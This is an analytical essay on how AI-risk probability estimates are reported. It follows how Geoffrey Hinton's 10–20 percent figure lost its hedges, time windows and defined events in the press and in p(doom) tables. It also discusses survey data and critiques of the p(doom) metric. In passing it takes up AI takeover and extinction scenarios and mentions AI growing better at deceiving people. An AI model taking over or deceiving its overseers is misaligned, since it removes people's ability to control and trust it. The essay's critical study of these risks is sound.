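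But the increase is the reporter's inference, and it goes against Hinton's own first answer when he was asked about it. Hinton may have become more worried between saying "10 percent" one year and "10 to 20" the next. Or he may have become more candid about how rough the first number was, since the new range still includes it. If the estimate did rise, it had risen by June, so the rise was not news in December.

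The figures are also comparable only if they assume the same thing about regulation. The 10 percent that Roose reported assumed that AI would not be strongly regulated, and the accounts of the Today interview that cite an earlier 10 percent omit this condition. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2023 Hinton thought strong regulation would cut the risk from 10 percent to 4, and that such regulation was as likely as not. His overall estimate would then have been 7 percent. If the December range had no condition, even its lower end was an increase, and the headlines understated the change. If the range did assume weak regulation, its lower end was the same as the 2023 figure. The replies that NDTV quotes don't show whether it did.

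Macao News also seemed to attribute the rise to the speed of progress. In its opening sentence, Hinton shortens the odds while "saying the technology is developing 'much faster' than expected". By NDTV's account, though, he talked about speed when he was arguing for regulation. The reason he gave after "If anything" was the difficulty of controlling something cleverer than yourself, which was as true in 2023 as it was in 2024. Progress may well have worried him more too, and he did say that he hadn't expected the field to be where it was, but he didn't offer that as the explanation for 20 percent.

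All five reports call Hinton a godfather of AI, and Proto Thema also calls him a "father" of AI. He told BNN Bloomberg that the name dates from a meeting more than a decade earlier, where he was the senior person and kept interrupting, and Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, started calling him the godfather. "It wasn't intended as complimentary, I don't think," he said. By December 2024 the name served as a credential, usually close to a mention of his Nobel Prize, and made the percentage look more like a finding.

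### Extinction, or something else

Three of the five reports give the 10 to 20 percent range as the probability of human extinction. Macao News uses "catastrophe" in its headline and later in the article, and "wiping out humanity" in its second paragraph, as if the terms were interchangeable. Proto Thema says in its first paragraph that the chances of extinction have gone up, but in its second it gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of "catastrophic consequences for humanity".

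Catastrophes include extinction as well as disasters that leave survivors, so a catastrophe must be at least as likely as extinction. If Hinton's 10 to 20 percent covers catastrophes in general, his figure for extinction is presumably lower, and the reports that used the word "extinction" overstated it. If it covers only extinction, his figure for catastrophe is presumably higher than any of the reports printed.

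In the replies that NDTV quotes, Hinton uses neither word. By NDTV's paraphrase, the interviewer had asked about an "apocalypse", and he answered with a number. His examples, a baby that manages its mother and adults in charge of a three-year-old, are about control. Most three-year-olds are alive and well, so the comparison, taken by itself, describes a fairly gentle takeover. In a 2025 television interview, Fortune reported, he applied the same range to AI taking over and called it a "wild guess".

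Still, the reporters were probably right to take the word "extinction" from Hinton's 2023 estimate, which was of extinction. He was asked on Today whether that estimate had changed, and by answering "Not really" he presumably accepted its terms. Someone who heard only the broadcast would have had to know about the earlier estimate to be sure he meant extinction.

### The other four questions

The time window has the same origin. The 30 years appear in all five reports and in none of Hinton's quoted answers. They match the period in the 2023 estimate, and "Not really" carries them over along with the event. In the interview itself the period that came up was 20 years, within which, he said, most experts in the field expected AI to become smarter than people. He found this "a very scary thought". Put those two periods together and the public range looks less extreme than it does on its own.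 Taking the 60 percent chance of smarter-than-human AI within 30 years that was assumed above, a 10 to 20 percent risk of extinction over the same period means that such an AI would destroy us in somewhere between a sixth and a third of cases. (He later gave a shorter window.)

The coverage conveyed the role of regulation better than its headlines did. Hinton told the programme that only government regulation could force big companies to do more research on safety, because their profit motive wouldn't. DY365 described the danger as one of "unregulated AI development", and Macao News said under its headline that a failure to regulate could wipe out humanity within a generation. Common Dreams built its headline on the demand for strict rules. Readers of any of these reports would have understood that Hinton wanted regulation and thought it would help. They would not have learned whether Hinton's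 estimate of 10 to 20 percent depended on governments failing to regulate, and so whether a new law should lower it.

The broadcast and the METR session differ most in the reasons Hinton gave for the figure. On Today he argued that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones. The argument is serious, but it doesn't lead to 10 or 20 percent. If a baby controlling its mother really is the only example, a person might easily conclude that the risk is well over half, as Hinton had. He then lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent to allow for his colleagues' views. NDTV and Macao News leave out that step, so their readers get an argument for a risk well over half followed by an estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

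For the same reason, the range is misleading about how uncertain he was. Most people would read "10% to 20%" as an estimate with a margin of error and assume that the speaker's own best guess was inside it, perhaps around 15. Hinton's was above 50 percent. Neither NDTV nor Macao News mentioned the higher figure. They can hardly be blamed, since Hinton said he preferred not to give it, but their readers came away thinking that he saw at least an 80 percent chance that humanity would survive the next 30 years. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still gave his estimate as 10 to 20 percent.

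## Hinton's "wild guess" on television, 2025 and 2026

Four months after the *Today* programme, Hinton talked again to Brook Silva-Braga, the CBS reporter who had asked him for a number in 2023. According to CBS (2025), they met at the Toronto offices of Radical Ventures, an investment firm, and the network broadcast the interview on 26 April.

Fortune published the full answer two days later in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025). Hinton asked viewers to consider the possibility that AI systems become much smarter than people and then "just take over". He said the probability of this was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly all the experts could agree on that. He then said he happened to agree with Elon Musk that there was "sort of" a 10 to 20 percent chance, and called this a "wild guess".

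On the five questions, Hinton's answer was clearer than the one on *Today*. The event was an AI takeover, the estimate was a guess, and he gave two ranges, one wide and one narrow. He set no time window. He only partly stated a condition. In Nolan's paraphrase, he thought takeover was more likely if the world kept treating AI as a way to make profits.

### What "1 to 99" adds

In 2023 Hinton gave Silva-Braga a range between "naught percent and 100 percent", which excluded nothing. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange. A range of 1 to 99 percent excludes people at both ends. In June 2025 Hinton told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities". In the same answer, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called LeCun's position, below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky's, close to certainty, extreme.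 "Pretty much all the experts" therefore leaves out LeCun, one of the three people who shared the Turing Award.

The range from 1 to 99 percent is much wider than it looks next to "10 to 20". A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, and 99 percent is odds of 99 to 1, so the two ends differ by a factor of 9,801. Going from 10 percent (1 to 9) to 20 percent (1 to 4) multiplies the odds by only 2.25. Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. Suppose researchers keep making independent discoveries, each twice as likely in a world where AI will take over as in one where it won't. One such discovery would move someone from 10 percent to about 18, while moving them from 1 percent to 99 would take fourteen.

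The wide range shows viewers that the experts could be wrong by a huge margin in either direction, while the narrow one suggests that a single good experiment might settle the matter.

An estimate of 10 to 20 percent doesn't follow from a range of 1 to 99 percent. Someone who knew only that the answer lay in the wider range, and had no reason to favour either end, would say 50. To get down to 10 or 20, Hinton needed another reason for optimism. In June 2024 he told METR his reason was that other people thought the risk was lower than he did. A year later he told Bartlett, in remarks quoted in a blog post by Awesome Capital (2025), that the number was "just gut" and rested on the thought that people still build these systems and are "pretty ingenious". Perhaps he held both reasons all along, but a viewer who wanted to dispute the number would have to poll his colleagues to answer the first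 and look at the state of safety research to answer the second.

"Very likely more than 1%" also makes more sense as a remark about where the estimate would end up if people understood the problem properly than as a report of Hinton's own belief. People can usually tell whether they think something is more than 1 percent likely. On that reading, the wide range reflects everyone's ignorance, while the 10 to 20 percent was Hinton's own leaning that day.

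### What the write-ups kept

Nolan's headline uses Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which is charming now but may be dangerous when it grows up. Her first paragraph says AI could take control of humans, and she gives the numbers later, with the hedge.

TechSpot, a technology news site, gave Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent in its first paragraph. The words "wild guess" appear many paragraphs later, and the article does not mention the 1 to 99 percent range.

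CBS News' own article, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, reports that Hinton "estimates a 10% to 20% risk" that AI will eventually take control. It omits both the wide range and the hedge.

| Write-up | Where "10 to 20" first appears | 1% to 99% | "Wild guess" | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Nolan) | Middle of the article | Yes | Yes, straight after the figure | AI will "take over" |
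| TechSpot | First paragraph | No | Yes, far down | AI takes control from humans |
| CBS News | Middle of the article | No | No | AI takes control from humans |
| Fox 5 New York | Second paragraph | No | No | AI "might take control" |

In the last row, Fox 5 New York's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) credits CBS News for its information. CBS News had already cut the hedge, so a reporter working from its article would not have seen it. Fox 5 also made its own changes. It wrote that Hinton "projects" the risk, which suggests a model and some data, and it put "dire" in quotation marks in the headline, though nobody uses the word in the article.

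TechSpot also seems to have worked from the CBS News article. It has the same quotations about the tiger cub and about people not having "got it yet", the same "eventually", and the same disappointment with Google. But it also has "wild guess", which isn't in that article, so its writer must have gone to the video or to another report. Anyone at CBS or Fox 5 could have done the same. (TechSpot's quotation is slightly too neat. Where Nolan has "sort of 10% to 20%", TechSpot has "there's a 10 to 20 percent chance", still inside quotation marks.)

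The number was not in the headlines at Fortune, CBS News, Fox 5 or TechRadar (*The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*), which is a little surprising given how often editors had used it at the end of 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, warned in its headline of a "superintelligence takeover" within the next two decades. The article mentions a period of 4 to 19 years, but compares it with Hinton's earlier timeline for the development of superintelligent AI. The headline turned a forecast of when the technology would arrive into a deadline for losing control, much as Fortune's headline did with Bengio's "five to ten years" that autumn.

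### "Wipe us out"

None of the four articles in the table gives the 10 to 20 percent as a chance of extinction. TechSpot comes closest, mentioning an "extinction-level event" a few paragraphs after the figure, but as a separate concern connected with military weapons. The reporters were careful on this point, but Hinton himself soon applied the figure to extinction, telling Bartlett in June that he often says there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping us out.

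On 9 July he appeared by video at AI for Good, a conference in Geneva, where Nicholas Thompson interviewed him. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has a transcript. Going by Hinton's public comments, Thompson put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and asked if that was right. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, adding that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them.

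Thompson then jokingly asked how the tiger cub would devour everyone in the room, or whether it would be 20 percent of them. The transcript runs the two voices together here, but apparently Hinton clarified that he meant a 20 percent chance that it devours all of us. A 20 percent chance that all eight billion people die and a certainty that 20 percent of them die both come to 1.6 billion expected deaths, but in the second case 6.4 billion people survive.

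Within a minute, the wording had shifted from "something catastrophic" to extinction, and Hinton had confirmed both. The summary at the top of Digital Watch's page returned to the milder "catastrophic harm" and left out the gut feelings, which appear further down.

The time window had changed as well. In December 2024, newspapers had reported an estimate of 10 to 20 percent over 30 years. If the danger is the same every year, 20 percent over 20 years is about 1.1 percent a year, or 28 percent over 30 years, well above the top of the earlier range. Nothing suggests that Hinton had done this calculation or meant to announce an increase. Thompson offered him a round number and he accepted it, "more or less".

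Later in the session Thompson brought up Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would be reading most medical images within about five years. Hinton said he had been wrong by about a factor of three. Thompson multiplied the five years by three and got 2031. Hinton, still on the line, corrected him. "No, I didn't mean exactly a factor of three," he said.

### Two CNN anchors

CNN asked Hinton about the figure twice in eight months, and the anchors attached it to different events.

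On CNN's *State of the Union* on 28 December 2025, Jake Tapper said Hinton had put the chance that AI "takes over the world" at 10 to 20 percent. Tapper said viewers might think this alarmist, then asked, "But that's a very real fear of yours, right?" Hinton said yes, and that many other people in the tech world shared it. Neither described the figure as a guess. But Tapper had asked whether the fear was real, not whether the number was right, and a person can fear something without being able to estimate its probability.

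On 12 August 2026 Phil Mattingly, standing in for Tapper on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), quoted him as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "will wipe out humanity", and asked if anything had made him pull back from the worst case. Hinton dealt with the number before he answered. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he said. There was no good evidence to base it on, because it was all so new. (The following month Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, set this answer beside an attack on the figure by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.)

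| Appearance | Who said the number | Event | Window | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, April 2025 | Hinton | AI takes over | None | "Wild guess" |
| The Diary Of A CEO, June 2025 | Hinton | AI wipes us out | None | "Just gut" |
| AI for Good, July 2025 | Thompson | Something catastrophic, then everyone dies | 20 years | "Gut feelings" |
| CNN, December 2025 | Tapper | AI takes over the world | None | None |
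| CNN, August 2026 | Mattingly | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Wild guess", "gut feeling" |

From July 2025, interviewers brought up Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate themselves, and he sometimes expressed doubt about it. By then the estimate had become part of how they introduced him, along with his Nobel Prize.

The figure also stopped changing with his views. In December 2025 he told Tapper he was probably more worried than he had been two years before, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had got better at deceiving people. In August 2026 he told Mattingly that one idea had made him "a little less scared in the last year or so". The two statements are compatible because they compare different dates, but his estimate was 10 to 20 percent in June 2024 and stayed there throughout. A range this wide can cover some changes of mind, but a subjective probability is supposed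 to change with the evidence, and he was using this one more like a slogan.

*‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) covered the December broadcast for Fortune without mentioning Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate. Ma led with the forecast about jobs, which was reasonable because, unlike the probability, it was new. His article muddled numbers too. Hinton had said that AI could once do a minute's worth of coding and could now do hour-long projects, but Ma wrote that AI can do in minutes what used to take an hour, which is a claim about speed rather than the length of the task.

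### Why takeover and extinction need different numbers

An AI takeover must be at least as likely as extinction caused by one, and the two probabilities can be about the same only if a takeover nearly always causes extinction. Christiano's estimates imply that most people would survive in about half of takeovers. At that rate, a 15 percent chance of takeover would mean a 7.5 percent chance of mass death.

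Hinton may think a takeover would nearly always be fatal. He told Thompson that AIs might keep something like people around to run the power stations, but would have no need of them after that. In conversation, "take over" often means a hostile takeover, and someone who means that can switch between the two phrases without noticing.

His own proposal makes this harder to believe. In August 2026 he told Mattingly that people could survive either by keeping power over the AIs, which he thought would be very difficult once they are much smarter than us, or by building them to care more about us than about themselves. A year earlier, at a conference in Las Vegas, he had called the second approach giving them "maternal instincts". Under that approach people would survive but would probably have lost control, as a baby has no control over its mother beyond being loved. If Hinton thinks keeping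 control is very difficult and also has some hope for the maternal plan, then his probability of AI ending up in charge ought to be a good deal higher than his probability of extinction, and 10 to 20 percent can't be his figure for both.

In a clip at the start of Tapper's programme, Hinton says that if we can't figure out a solution, "we will be toast". Taken literally, this means disaster is almost certain without a solution. An overall risk of 10 to 20 percent would then mean he gives people an 80 to 90 percent chance of finding one, unless he doubts that AI will ever become capable enough to be that dangerous. That is very optimistic for someone who thinks the big companies are making AI smarter and smarter "without worrying about all the other aspects of a being". His private estimate of above 50 percent would fit the clip better.

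### Who lost the hedge, and who lost the event

In fairness to the press, Hinton kept repeating the number. He gave it to METR and to *Today*, then to CBS and to Bartlett, and he let Thompson and Tapper say it for him. He believes that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, but he estimated it in public for more than a year and could expect the press to print it. He could instead have stopped at "more than 1% and less than 99%", or argued from a threshold, as Bengio does.

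There is also a more technical defence of reporters who leave out Hinton's doubt. If 15 percent is his best guess, a person who had to bet today should bet at 15 percent, however Hinton arrived at it. Doubt about the number makes no difference to a single bet, so omitting it doesn't change the odds.

But hardly anyone reading the news has to place that bet. Readers are deciding how much to believe, whether to be surprised when the next expert says 2 percent or 60, and whether research is worth paying for, and the doubt matters a great deal to those decisions. Someone who read Fox 5's "projects" and later heard Hinton say 40 percent would think something dramatic had happened, while someone who had watched the interview would think he had made another guess. "In what he called a wild guess" is seven words, and CBS News, whose reporter was in the room, found space to say that none of the AI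 companies had told it how much computing power they use for safety. keenon's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, a page for a podcast interview, gives the 10 to 20 percent and explains in the next sentence that the figure is Hinton's way of saying he has no more idea than anyone else.

So the outlets are mostly to blame for omitting the hedge, which Hinton stated in four of the five appearances, but he caused most of the confusion over whether his estimate was for extinction or takeover. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave Fortune's readers a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI "wiping out humans", less than a year after Nolan had reported the same range for takeover in the same magazine. Hinton's own past statements supported both versions.

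In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything with the number, only conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If someone tells you that a car has a 10 percent chance of rolling over, he said, you don't get in, and most people wouldn't get in at 1 percent either. The lower end of the range he gave CBS, which most of the write-ups had left out, would have been enough for that argument.

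## Tables that put the figures side by side

Once several well-known people had given a figure, websites began to list the figures together. The compilers took them from interviews, articles and social media posts, and usually kept a name, a percentage and a few words of explanation.

The term p(doom) reached the general press in the middle of 2023. That July, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for a few months. Three explainers followed in December. Kevin Roose's New York Times article came out on 6 December and Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) the next day, apparently along with a Fast Company guide that promised to show readers how to calculate their own score.

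The Fast Company guide probably appeared on 7 December, the date given in a summary on an aggregator site, Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023). Wikipedia dates the guide to 12 July, which would put it five months ahead of the others, but somebody probably read the American date 12/07 as 12 July. The December date also fits the guide's figure for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of 10 to 25 percent, a range that Wikipedia elsewhere traces to a post from October 2023.

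Best of AI's summary describes p(doom) as a scale from zero to 100 on which people have scores, which makes it sound as if everyone's estimate had been measured in the same way.

### Three entries and their sources

In the first half of 2025, Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed 21 people, and Roose and Fast Company supplied the figures for 10 of them. Old copies of the article on other websites show how editors changed the entries for the three pioneers.

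Hinton's entry was then "10% to >50%", with a footnote about a 30-year period and the absence of strong regulation. It combined two separate remarks as if they were one person's range for a single question. The 10 percent came from Roose, and the footnote applied only to that figure. The "more than 50" was the private view that Hinton had described to METR, without a period or a condition. By June 2025 Wikipedia listed only ">50%", with no footnote, so the most famous range in the debate was missing from the table. In August the entry became "10-20% (all-things-considered); >50% (independent impression)", and it has stayed that way. The labels are forecasters' jargon, not Hinton's words, but they describe what he told METR better than most newspapers have.

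In the first half of 2025, Bengio's entry was 20 percent and cited the ABC article in which he had given that figure. By June it had wrongly become 50 percent, with the same source and footnote. The footnote gives two of the three steps in his calculation and includes the number 50 but not 20. An editor checking the entry against it may have mistakenly changed the figure to match.

The mistake was still in Wikipedia's table in March 2026, at least nine months later. Editors have since restored the 20 percent figure and added Bengio's own sentence about it to the footnote.

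LeCun's entry is "<0.01%", and its only source is TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024. The article gives that figure and adds that it is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but it doesn't quote him or say when or where he gave the estimate. It refers readers to an outside list for more estimates, and its wording is very close to the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. An early draft of that list describes LeCun as "one of three godfathers of AI, works at Meta" and adds "less likely than an asteroid".

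PauseAI's list and TechRadar also share an error about Hinton. An early draft of the list gives his figure as the chance of extinction "in the next 30 years if unregulated". A later draft and TechRadar both give 20 years and omit the condition.

LeCun's percentage therefore probably went from PauseAI to TechRadar to Wikipedia, and none of them quotes him giving it. He may have given it somewhere, but it looks more like somebody's conversion of his asteroid comparison into a number. That number depends on which asteroid he had in mind and over what period. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million, or 0.0001 percent. A limit of 0.01 percent is a hundred times higher. Asteroids about a kilometre across, which might kill a large part of humanity but not everyone, hit roughly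 every 500,000 years, so the chance is about 0.02 percent a century.

In September 2026 Axios quoted a different comparison from LeCun, who said that any guess was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who thinks the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year would put it at 63 percent over a century, and "a lot less likely" than that could still be several percent. LeCun surely means something much smaller, given that he has "zero concerns" about extinction, but we can't get a figure from his comparison, and the table still lists him at 0.01 percent.

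Other people's statements have been reported less accurately. In June 2025 Wikipedia listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at ">50%". The source was a 2016 CNN article that quoted him saying at a tech forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor had turned "most likely" into a number ten years after Altman's remark. His entry later became ">0%", which excludes only an estimate of zero. The March 2026 version lists one man at minus 60 to minus 50 percent, based on a post that was presumably a joke.

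### Why the entries can't be ranked

Here are the three pioneers' entries again, with answers to some of the questions that a reader would need to ask.

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in Wikipedia's table | 10–20%, and above 50% | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| Event | Most naturally, extinction | Mass death, or severe harm to human rights and democracy | Humanity wiped out |
| Time window | None | Ten years for the technology, none for the catastrophe | None |
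| Condition | None stated | No relevant change in regulation | None stated |
| Basis | His own view, before and after allowing for his colleagues' | Several judgements multiplied together | Probably a comparison with an asteroid |

Hinton and Bengio could swap places in the ranking if they answered the same question. PauseAI's list includes a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which domain experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent. If the same ratio held for Bengio, his 20 percent for catastrophe would mean 5 percent for extinction, well below Hinton's public range. Bengio would also presumably give a lower figure if he expected governments to regulate. LeCun would come last on any reasonable reading, as he does in the ranking.

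Wikipedia's table for a time listed Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, at 0 percent, the same figure as Marc Andreessen, a technology investor. According to a footnote in the August 2025 version, Sutton did not consider human extinction necessarily bad. If the footnote was right, he could have thought extinction quite likely and still have been listed at 0 percent.

PauseAI ranks people from most to least pessimistic, and warns that their definitions differ and that many of them give no time horizon, which makes comparing "a bit difficult". It then makes the comparison look easier by mixing ordinary dangers into the ranking. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette comes just below Amodei, and ten pulls come just below Yudkowsky. With six chambers and a fresh spin each time, one pull has a 1 in 6 chance of death, and ten pulls have

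1 − (5/6)^10 = 84%.

These are calculations from a known mechanism, and the yearly risk of a shark attack, at the bottom of the list, comes from counting attacks. A hunch looks more solid than it is when listed next to them. Hinton was less pessimistic than Bengio in the early draft but is more pessimistic in the later list, because he had "recently" said it was "Kinda 50-50" whether humanity would get a good outcome. A bad outcome needn't be extinction, so his new position doesn't show that he had become more afraid of extinction.

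The entries aren't always separate opinions either. TechRadar quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". A year later, on CBS, Hinton said that he happened to agree with Musk. The table gives each of them a row, so averaging the column may count one opinion twice.

### What the survey's median hides

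A survey at least puts the same question to many people. Katja Grace and colleagues published the AI Impacts survey in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15 percent of those invited. Different random groups answered different versions of the question about extinction:

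| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version describes only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than that of the first. Yet its median is twice as high. The question may have brought a particular disaster to mind, and people tend to find a disaster more likely when they can picture it. If a few words can double specialists' typical answer on a questionnaire, the exact figure a guest gives on live radio can't mean very much.

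The median is the answer in the middle when all the answers are in order. It shows nothing about how far the others are from it. If 51 people out of 100 say 5 percent and 49 say 90, the median is 5, exactly as it would be if everybody said 5. The mean helps here. In the 100-year version, the lower half of the respondents all answered 5 percent or less, so their average was at most 5. For the overall mean to reach 14.4, the average of the upper half must have been at least

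2 × 14.4 − 5 = 23.8%.

Bengio's 20 percent and Hinton's public range would therefore be fairly ordinary in the more worried half of the field, though they look alarming beside the median of 5 percent. The comparison is inexact because the researchers were estimating extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Bengio's estimate covers a broader catastrophe. Hinton's private figure is high even for the more worried half, at more than twice the lowest average that half could have had. LeCun's estimate is far below the median, but many respondents may have given similarly low ones.

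Survey results also depend on who responds. The Fast Company guide reported a survey of AI engineers whose average p(doom) was 40, and PauseAI includes the result with a warning that the method may be flawed. A low response rate could have skewed the AI Impacts survey too, in either direction, because worried researchers may be keener to answer questions about extinction, but so may sceptics who want to register a protest.

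### Objections from people who fear AI

Many of the complaints about p(doom) come from people who think the danger is large. One is Yudkowsky, whom the tables list at over 95 percent. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He thinks the number now works like an astrological sign. He also complains that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how things will go, that most have had no training in calibration, and that forcing an intuition into a percentage may damage the intuition.

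His first objection is the most important for anyone reading a table. He wants "action-conditional doom", an estimate of the risk if people do a particular thing. The entry for PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, for example, implies a p(doom) of 40 percent, with a note that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Suppose that 50 of those 60 points are worlds in which a pause happens and works. The other 50 points are worlds without a pause, and they include all 40 points of doom, so his risk without a pause is 40/50, or 80 percent. Somebody else might also say 40 percent but think that a pause would make no difference, and the two should vote for different things despite their identical scores.

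Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Several people who replied to the post found this question harder to answer than the one it was meant to replace. One asked whether he meant a treaty's policy or a national regulator's. Another imagined asking somebody in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, when no policy could guarantee that. But a third, who had once settled a long dispute about free speech by discussing specific rules for social media, thought that arguments about policies are more often productive than arguments about beliefs.

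Isaac King's essay against the term p(doom) is mostly about persuasion. He argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone strange, so an audience that hears them together is likely to reject both. He recommends practising percentages on harmless subjects, such as whether you'll go to a party, and using plain phrases in public, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He also thinks p(doom) has become a password for members of a subculture. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers some support for this, describing a Bay Area workshop where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom).

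Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an estimate when an interviewer asked for one. He said that he wasn't very confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely suggests that they matter.

The best reply to all this is that avoiding numbers doesn't make people clearer. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, told Fortune (2026) how likely she thought it was, saying "It's not zero." That is no more informative than "a real risk" or Hinton's "not inconceivable". The post about Yudkowsky's thread defends ranges for this reason. Numbers can also be checked for consistency. Someone who gives 20 percent for extinction and 10 percent for takeover has to explain the extra 10 points, and may have a good answer (a war fought with AI weapons, perhaps), but nobody can catch an inconsistency between "serious"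 and "considerable".

This reply seems right about rough numbers, but it only defends estimates of a specified event. One of its strongest proponents, who called it "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover, also complained that p(doom) runs together takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable in the future. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups the same material by whether people think outside controls on AI would be enough, and marks those who build or fund the systems. Readers can at least see what each person believes about the problem before they see the estimate.

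The Yudkowsky post proposes asking for two numbers, one for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and one for the overall risk, including the chance that nobody builds it. A commenter pointed out that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and predicted that people would quote the first number as if it were the second. The compilers of PauseAI's list had already dropped a condition in this way, giving Hinton's estimate as 10 percent "if unregulated" in one draft and as 10 percent in the next.

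## September 2026, when the figures reached a mass audience

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed a passage in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

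Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, a colleague who was staying, did. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

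Hubinger's estimate was clearer than most of Hinton's. He stated the event and the time window, and he honestly described the basis for his estimate with "I personally think". But he stated no condition, and "more than 10 percent" is only a lower limit, so he could have believed the probability was 11 percent or 60 percent. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, also reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how later ones might wipe people out.

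Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. That is partly true of Hinton. His private estimate was well above his public one, but he told METR this was because his colleagues disagreed with him.

### A hundred million views

Coxon's post had over 110 million views by Wednesday. Forlini (2026) put the total at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so one person scrolling past it three times can add three views.

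According to GDN Online, Hubinger's post had more than 10 million views, about a tenth as many as Coxon's. Most people who saw Coxon's post therefore probably learned of the 10 percent figure from a news story or someone else's retelling.

Another Fortune article (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but that the reach and the political climate had changed. Politicians reacted quickly. On the Wednesday, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Sir Keir Starmer, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI and citing Hubinger's comments, the British radio station Gaydio reported. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders was already organising a briefing for senators.

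Some news outlets soon confused the two men. HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* combined Coxon's resignation with Hubinger's job as a safety researcher and his ten-year window. Coxon had worked on pretraining and wrote about the end of the decade, and Hubinger did not quit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 credited Coxon with Hubinger's percentage.

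The two deadlines are easy to confuse because both contain the word "decade". In September 2026, the end of the decade was a little over three years away (or four, if the decade ends in 2030), while "the next decade" runs to September 2036. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10 percent over that period and the same every year, about 3.4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2029.

Some people suspected a sales technique. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told BBC Radio that some of it could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In an interview published as Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a good defence of Coxon, but it doesn't apply to the percentage, because Hubinger still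 worked at Anthropic.

The small technology site tbreak explained that the warning was "a personal assessment from a senior researcher, not a company forecast". Hubinger's wording had made this slightly unclear, because he wrote "we really do earnestly believe" in one sentence but gave a number only in the next, where he wrote "I personally think".

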